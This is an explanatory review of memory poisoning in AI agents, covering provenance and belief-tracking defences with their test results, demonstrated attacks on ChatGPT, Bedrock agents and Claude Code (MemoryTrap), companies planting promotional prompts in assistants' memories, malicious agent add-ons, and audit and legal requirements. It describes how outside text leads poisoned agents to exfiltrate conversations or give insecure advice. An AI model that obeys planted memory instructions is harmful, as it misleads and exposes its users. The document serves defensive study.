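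MemLineage therefore also keeps a derivation graph. For each new entry, it records which earlier entries were in the context window and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence. Every entry has a trust label from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new entry gets its label from this rule:

label = the highest label among parents whose weight exceeds τ

The threshold τ sets how much influence a source must have to pass on its label. If a web page with label 3 has an influence weight of 0.9 on a summary, and τ is 0.3, the summary also gets label 3. A note based on the summary inherits the label in the same way. Ouyang and Hou prove that the untrusted label persists along any path on which every weight is above the threshold.

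When the agent calls a sensitive tool, such as one that sends money, writes files or contacts an outside server, a program checks the labels of the memories used to set the call's parameters. Depending on the operator's policy, it can refuse the call, ask the user, or remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again. It can also replace a suspect value. For example, if an outside to-do list supplied the recipient of a payment, the program can substitute the recipient named on a trusted bill. The agent may still recall untrusted memories for other purposes.

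The main test compared three set-ups against scripted versions of three attacks:

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unregistered writer plants an entry | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Poison enters under the agent's own signature | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent derives the poison from outside text through summaries | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

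The test used no live language model, and the attacks didn't adapt to the defence. It shows that the rules work when the graph is right, but not how often the graph would be right in practice.

Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking cases with a real model. In a deliberately vulnerable set-up, the attacks succeeded in all six cases without MemLineage and in none with it. The standard attack succeeded in only one of the six cases without a defence, because the model resisted the others. Six cases are too few to establish a low failure rate, since zero successful attacks are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 39%.

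MemLineage fails when it underestimates an influence. In one test, the weights fell along a chain of summaries from 0.9 to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With the threshold τ at 0.3, the first four links pass on the untrusted label, but the fifth doesn't. By default, MemLineage labels an entry "trusted" if none of its parents has a weight above the threshold, so the poison is now indistinguishable from the agent's own sound notes. An operator can make "untrusted" the default, but this causes more false alarms. An attacker might also stay below the threshold by spreading a claim across many pages, or by manipulating the language model that estimates the weights. Ouyang and Hou added protections against that manipulation.

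The safest weighting gives every entry in the context window a weight of 1. This would also cover the undeclared copying that defeated MemTX, as long as the software recorded what the agent had read. But one untrusted page would then taint every note the agent wrote while the page was in its context, including unrelated notes.

Lin and colleagues' deletion system, LinEra, suggests how far such labels could spread, because it records each memory as depending on everything the agent could see when writing it. Forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the agent had summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. A designer can therefore greatly reduce the number of memories that broad labels affect by having the agent write each note from less text.

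### The Explicit Belief system

Li and colleagues at the University of Liverpool combine several of these signals in their Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System. Each belief record has five parts:

- **Strength:** how firmly the agent holds the belief.
- **Uncertainty:** how unsure the agent is about it.
- **Evidence trace:** links to the evidence for it.
- **Source reliability:** how far to trust the source.
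- **Vulnerability:** how open the belief is to manipulation, for example through urgency or flattery.

The "Cognitive Firewall" rejects or limits large changes that rest on pressure more than evidence. The prototype first computes the quality of the evidence, q, from the evidence's support for the claim, e, and the source's reliability, s. It then computes a mismatch score, m:

q = αe + βs, where α + β = 1 and α > β

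m = (1 − q) × the greater of two risk scores, for pressure in the message and for coordination among its sources

For illustration, let α = 0.6 and β = 0.4. An urgent message claiming that everyone has already switched to the new back-up server has e = 0.1, s = 0.3 and a pressure score of 0.9. Its mismatch is 0.82 × 0.9, or about 0.74. A calm message with a link to the changed configuration might have e = 0.9, s = 0.8 and a pressure score of 0.1, for a mismatch of about 0.01.

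A calmly worded lie with no sign of coordination gets a mismatch score of 0, no matter how weak its evidence is. The score alone would therefore miss the false facts that evade content screens, so a separate rule requires traceable evidence of a minimum quality before the system commits any change.

The system also limits the size of each change, and the limit shrinks as the agent's uncertainty about the belief grows, reaching zero at maximum uncertainty. This seems backwards, since an agent that knows little about a subject should update its beliefs more readily.

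The system traces agreeing sources back to their origins to guard against manufactured consensus, so ten accounts that repeat one document count as one piece of evidence. The system also compares the total change in a belief over time with the total evidence for it, which could expose an attacker who moves the belief in small steps.

The prototype's larger test used 1,013 cases designed to draw deceptive responses from Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that processes text and images. A second model judged which responses were unsafe. The table gives percentages. Its last column is based on 100 harmless cases.

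| Defence | Unsafe responses that got through | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.92 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 38.01 | 11 |
| Language model's judgment alone | 3.65 | 25 |
| Explicit Belief system | 8.19 | 1 |

The language model alone stopped more unsafe responses than the full system but blocked a quarter of the harmless cases. The exact rates are uncertain because another judge model agreed with the original in only about 82% of the cases compared.

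In 400 other cases, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini had to choose a tool after reading an untrusted memory note. It chose the attacker's tool in 6.50% of cases without a defence and in 0% with the Explicit Belief system. A plain list of trusted tools also reduced the rate to 0%, so this test is no reason to prefer the more complex system.

Neither test covers long-lived memory, where an agent stores a belief, revises it and acts on it weeks later. The paper's figures for emotional reframing and deception in the game Werewolf come from simulations of processes that Li and colleagues assumed, so they illustrate the idea without testing it on real agents.

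A further experiment tested memory more closely by following updates over four rounds. The attacks used repeated sources, gradual drift in what a trusted source said, and beliefs that grew stronger than their evidence. An undefended GPT-4o-mini agent committed 74 of 240 unsafe updates. A list of verified sources reduced that to 24, and the full system reduced it to zero. The full system also allowed all 219 legitimate updates that the agent had approved. When the researchers removed the checks on shared origins and accumulated change, all 74 unsafe updates got through again. This is good evidence that those checks stop the attacks they target, but the same team designed the checks and the attacks, and an agent's memory may go through far more than four rounds in months of use.

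### What blocking costs

All these defences can block true changes as well as false ones. Singh measured this by sending true corrections through a channel with a ceiling of 0.3. The ceiling reduced Nous's accuracy on scenarios with contradictions from 100% to 54%. Accuracy was still 88% where conflicting statements were rare, but only 21% where there were many false statements.

The ceiling treats a false web page about MongoDB and a correct one the same way, so it also stops honest corrections, just as it stopped 50 false reports. In the coding assistant, Nous gave the wrong answer after a true correction from a low-trust source, while the assistant that stored everything gave the right one.

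*Utility Under Attack* found a similar problem with a defence that ranks untrusted memories lower in search results. The default penalty was too small to change anything. A larger penalty worked by excluding untrusted content, which is safe only if that content has no value.

There may be little room between these extremes. If all the relevant memories have search scores between 0.80 and 0.85, for example, a penalty of 0.001 will rarely change their order, while any penalty above 0.05 will put every untrusted memory below every trusted one. An agent that reads only the top few results may then never see a true correction from outside.

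To measure the trade-off directly, Li and colleagues used half of a larger set of harmless cases to choose a threshold that would block no more than a fixed share of them. They then tested the threshold on the other half and on the 1,013 deceptive cases.

| Largest share of harmless cases the designer will block | Unsafe responses that got through | Harmless cases blocked in the test |
|---|---|---|
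| 1% | 67.92% | 0% |
| 5% | 6.71% | 2.96% |
| 10% | 5.53% | 4.34% |
| 25% | 1.78% | 18.74% |

At the strictest limit on false blocks, the defence stopped no unsafe responses. Raising the limit to 5% let it stop many of them while blocking few additional harmless responses. Each further increase stopped only a few more unsafe responses and blocked many more harmless ones.

Suppose that these rates applied to belief changes, and that only 10 of 10,000 proposed changes were malicious. The 5% setting would let through about 0.7 malicious changes and block about 296 honest ones. The 25% setting would let through about 0.2 and block about 1,870. The stricter setting would therefore stop about 0.5 more malicious changes but block nearly 1,600 more honest ones, which might be worthwhile for bank details but not for most project notes.

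### Holding a change for confirmation

An agent can avoid some of this trade-off by holding a doubtful change until it has more evidence. MemLineage can ask the user before a sensitive action, and the Explicit Belief system can quarantine an update so that the agent doesn't act on it or pass it on while verification is pending. Holding a change this way preserves a true correction without letting a false one take effect. An auditor also gets a record of who confirmed the change and on what evidence.

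Holding an update also has drawbacks, because someone has to check the claim and the agent may act on a stale belief in the meantime. If the old back-up server shuts down tonight, keeping the old address until Monday could mean a weekend without back-ups.

In the following invented example, 80% of proposed changes are true, the check is always right, and costs are in arbitrary units.

| | New back-up server | New date format |
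|---|---|---|
| Cost of accepting a false change | 1,000 | 5 |
| Cost of rejecting a true change | 50 | 5 |
| Cost of checking | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of delaying a true change | 2 | 0 |
| **Expected cost of accepting at once** | **200** | **1** |
| **Expected cost of rejecting** | **40** | **4** |
| **Expected cost of holding** | **6.6** | **5** |

Holding is clearly best for the server and worst for the date format, so an agent should save its questions for changes that could do serious harm. But if the reviewer carelessly approved 30% of the false changes, the expected loss from holding the server change would rise to 66.6, more than from rejecting every such change. An attacker could encourage careless approval by sending so many proposals that the reviewer stopped reading them.

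The reviewer also needs to see the claim's source, because the agent's summary may not mention that the claim came from an outside page. The agent can check many facts against a trusted source, such as the live configuration file, without interrupting anyone.

There is little evidence on how well confirmation works in practice. In their main attack test, Ouyang and Hou had the system refuse instead of asking the user, and Li and colleagues leave measuring the overhead of verification to future experiments.

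Some designs limit what a confirmation permits. Lin and colleagues describe PerMIT, in which the user confirms an exact value for use with a particular tool. The developer could approve one server address for the back-up program without trusting the whole document. VerificAgent, another system in the survey, has people review candidate memories before it adds them to a fixed set. That should suit rules that rarely change, but each later correction would need another review.

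## Memory attacks and audit records in deployed products

In the poisoning experiments, researchers attacked agents they had set up themselves. Some evidence about deployed products comes from researchers who attack a product on their own machines and report the weakness to its maker. This shows that the attack worked against one version of the product. Security companies search email traffic and software marketplaces to learn whether anyone else is attempting it.

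### Demonstrations by researchers

In 2024, soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that a web page or document could plant false facts in it. The user only had to ask ChatGPT to read the page. OpenAI at first treated his report as a safety issue, not a security vulnerability. Rehberger then used a planted memory to make the ChatGPT app for Mac send the user's later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI stopped the app from sending conversations out this way, but outside text could still create memories.

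Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a similar demonstration in *When AI Remembers Too Much*. The team planted instructions in the long-term memory of an agent built with Amazon Bedrock, again through outside text that the agent read.

MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code, required more access. According to Cisco, whose researchers discovered it, the user has to ask the agent to set up an untrusted software project and approve the installation of its packages. Code from the project then runs with the user's own permissions and rewrites the agent's memory files for every project on the machine. In Cisco's test, the poisoned agent recommended storing a secret key in the project's shared source code and gave no warning. The altered memory files survived restarts, and turning off the memory feature didn't help because the attack turned it back on.

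Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) reports that MemoryTrap has been disclosed and fixed. Cisco reports that version 2.1.50 of Claude Code no longer puts user memories in the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. This gives memories less authority over the model, but would not by itself detect a false memory or stop a program from editing the memory files.

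According to Cisco, Anthropic's position is that the agent fully trusts the user of the machine and any script running as that user, and that users are responsible for vetting what they install. This is reasonable, since an attacker who can run code on a developer's machine can often steal files and passwords without touching the agent's memory. But altered memory can persist after the developer finds and deletes the malicious package, so the agent could still give insecure advice in every other project.

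In Forcepoint's August 2026 demonstration, *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan describes a travel assistant that reads a web page naming a fake emergency booking service. The assistant stores the name and recommends the service a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled. The accompanying program simulates this with fixed rules instead of a language model. The rules pick the false claim out of the page and repeat it. The demonstration did not attack a product, so there was nothing to fix.

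Faizan calls the example "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". Forcepoint, which sells security products, advertises the same research as coming from "a working proof of concept, not a hypothetical". The program illustrates how a false memory could cause harm, but it provides no evidence of how often a real assistant would store one.

The program also contains a defended agent, which can accept lies and reject honest notes, as content screens often do. It gives each memory 25 points for each of four warning signs, such as a word like "official" or an outside web address, and another 25 if no user has confirmed it. The agent refuses to use a memory that scores 50 or more. An unconfirmed lie such as "back-ups go to server B" would score only 25, so the agent would present it as "verified memory". It would reject an honest but unconfirmed note that back-ups go to "the official server",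 which would score 50. The fuller design in Faizan's article is more careful because it holds back a memory that contradicts an existing one until the user confirms it.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

O'Flaherty reported in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026) that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely. Whether that is right depends partly on who counts as an attacker.

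Nine months earlier, Microsoft (2026) had reported that companies were trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. Its researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers. The prompts told assistants, for example, to remember the company as a trusted source, and some included whole paragraphs of marketing copy. Companies hid them behind buttons such as "Summarize with AI", which open the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in. Free tools for making such links were available online.

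Companies had already planted advertisements in AI agents' memories, which is arguably a form of poisoning. The memory's owner did not knowingly ask for these entries. They could bias the agent's advice on money or health, though planting them is much less serious than stealing a database.

Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many people clicked the links, or how often an assistant then saved, retrieved and used the memory. It says the attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

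The count could also be too low. Microsoft drew it from links in email, so it would omit a button on a web page if nobody had emailed the link. The searches Microsoft recommends to other organisations look for words such as "remember" and "trusted", and a company could evade these searches by rewording its prompt. Microsoft also does not say how many links it reviewed, so readers cannot calculate a rate from the 50 prompts.

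Such figures can easily change when they are repeated. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, refers to over 50 companies, but that is apparently the number of prompts.

Most of the evidence on malicious use concerns skills, the add-ons that people publish for the agent OpenClaw. *ClawdPwned* examined 2,556 of them, judged 49 to be likely malicious, and named one as poisoning the agent's memory. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) examined what seems to be the same skill and concluded that it appeared to be an art project or social experiment, though with a dangerous mechanism. The two reports may therefore disagree about whether the clearest example of memory poisoning was malicious.

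VirusTotal also describes an add-on that adds lines about itself to the standing instruction files OpenClaw loads each time it runs. These lines can remain after the user deletes the add-on. Its creator calls it benign, but a criminal could use the same approach to weaken an agent's safety rules permanently.

Unit 42 found five malicious add-ons between February and May 2026 that the marketplace had not blocked. None of them planted memories. Some installed software that steals data, and one recommended financial products through links that paid its publisher a commission. That add-on fetched a new list of products from the publisher's website every time it ran, so the publisher could change the recommendations at any time and had more control than a planted memory would have given.

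Attackers have also altered files that work much like agent memory. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) reports a worm that changed the settings and instruction files of AI coding tools so it would run again in later sessions.

O'Flaherty's claim is therefore plausible for criminals who plant false memories. A likely reason is that those who can install software on a machine have quicker ways to make money. The claim would be misleading if readers applied it to commercial promotion or changes to an agent's instruction files.

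### What users and administrators can see

Suppose someone notices that an assistant keeps recommending the same supplier and suspects a planted memory. To investigate, they need to know what changed, on what evidence, from which source, and what else depended on it.

Microsoft 365 Copilot lists its saved memories in the settings, where users can delete them one by one or turn the feature off. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, ChatGPT has two kinds of memory, each of which users can turn on or off. One consists of details the user explicitly asked it to remember, and the other draws on past chats.

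Users may spot a strange entry in a list of current memories, but they can't tell from the list what it replaced. A December 2025 copy of OpenAI's help page described a dated history from which users could restore earlier versions of their saved memories. It is unclear whether ChatGPT still offers this. OpenAI now also provides a memory summary, and in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asks for version history and export. The summary can't replace a full list because it need not include every memory, according to OpenAI guidance cited in a reply to another forum thread, *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*

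In January 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT list any past chat that it used to answer a question about earlier conversations, according to release notes quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*. The user can open the chat and read it. But if ChatGPT got a claim from a web page during that chat, the link to the chat gives only part of the claim's provenance, and the user still has to find the page.

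GitHub's Copilot stores better evidence because its notes cite lines of code. A developer can easily read Claude Code's text files and could keep old copies for comparison. After an attack like MemoryTrap, however, the developer could not tell from a file's text whether the agent or a malicious program had written it.

Microsoft suggests that users who see a suspicious recommendation ask the assistant to explain it and provide references. This could expose a planted memory, but the same model writes the explanation with the poisoned memory still in its context. The explanation is also not a record of what happened when the assistant saved the memory.

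According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*, users who want to remove a remembered fact should delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared the fact, and any other copies, including those in the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. Deleting the chat alone may leave the saved memory in place. In effect, users have to trace the copies by hand, which software could do for them with a derivation graph. They would also have to remember what they did on the assistant's advice, such as signing a supplier contract.

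Administrators can also use Microsoft's security software to search up to 30 days of emails, Teams messages and link clicks for links containing suspicious prompts. If an employee clicked such a link in March and the assistant recommended the supplier in June, the click would no longer be in those records. Even a recent click would not prove that the assistant had saved anything.

OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. A longer record would help investigators, but it would also preserve information that the user asked to erase.

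None of the features described here lets a user fully answer all four questions. Copilot's citations and ChatGPT's links to past chats help with evidence, but they usually don't show the step in which outside text became a memory.

### What guidance and law require

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, lists this problem as entry ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The entry covers agents that carry untrusted input into later work, as its co-lead explains in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026). The co-lead also works at Cisco, where the MemoryTrap research was done.

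PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a security vendor's summary, lists five defences:

- checking content before the agent saves it
- separating the memories of different users and organisations
- scoring each entry's provenance
- letting unverified entries decay
- having a person review high-risk memories when the agent recalls them

The entry also recommends snapshots and version control, so that an operator can restore a poisoned store to an earlier state. Together with provenance, these would give an auditor much of a revision history. But a snapshot of the agent's beliefs doesn't show why they changed, and two changes to a belief between snapshots would look like one. OWASP's guidance is also voluntary.

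Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the organisation using it monitor its operation. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the logs must also include details such as the times of each use and the input that led to a match.

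High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and other listed purposes, as well as AI safety components in certain regulated products. An ordinary coding assistant would not normally qualify. The rules for the listed purposes were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

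Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a history of events but not of beliefs. Suppose a recruitment agent saves the note "graduates of this college rarely stay long" and later ranks applicants from that college lower because of it. A log might record only when the memory was updated and the rankings that followed. An auditor would also need the text of the note before and after the change, the evidence for it, and a record of which rankings used it. A regulator could argue that the log should contain these details because such a note creates a risk, but the article doesn't mention memory.

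Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a false memory first affected a decision eight months after the agent stored it, the company could already have lawfully deleted the record of how the agent acquired it, unless another law or the system's purpose required longer retention.

### How often attacks happen

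Disclosures can show that an attack is possible and that some people have attempted it, but not how common it is, because the number of cases researchers find depends on where they look and what they count.

Bitdefender, a security company, found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw add-ons it analysed from the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42. *ClawdPwned* reports 49 of 2,556, or 1.9%. The difference could come from the period, the sample or the definition of "malicious". Neither figure measures the share of users who installed a malicious add-on, and both include many attacks unrelated to memory.

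An absence of reports is also weak evidence that an attack is rare, especially when victims are unlikely to notice it. VirusTotal points out that altered instructions can change an agent's behaviour without any suspicious program running. As an illustration, if each successful attack had a 1% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, there would be about a 5% chance that 300 successful attacks produced no public report.

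Fixes also make the numbers harder to interpret. A demonstration against ChatGPT in 2024 or an early version of Claude Code doesn't show how many people still use a vulnerable version, or whether a small change to the attack would get past the fix.

The makers of assistants are in the best position to measure how often memory attacks happen. They could count how many memories came from a prefilled link or an outside document, how many of those the assistant later used, and how many users deleted them after seeing where they came from. Their systems would have to record each memory's origin when saving it.
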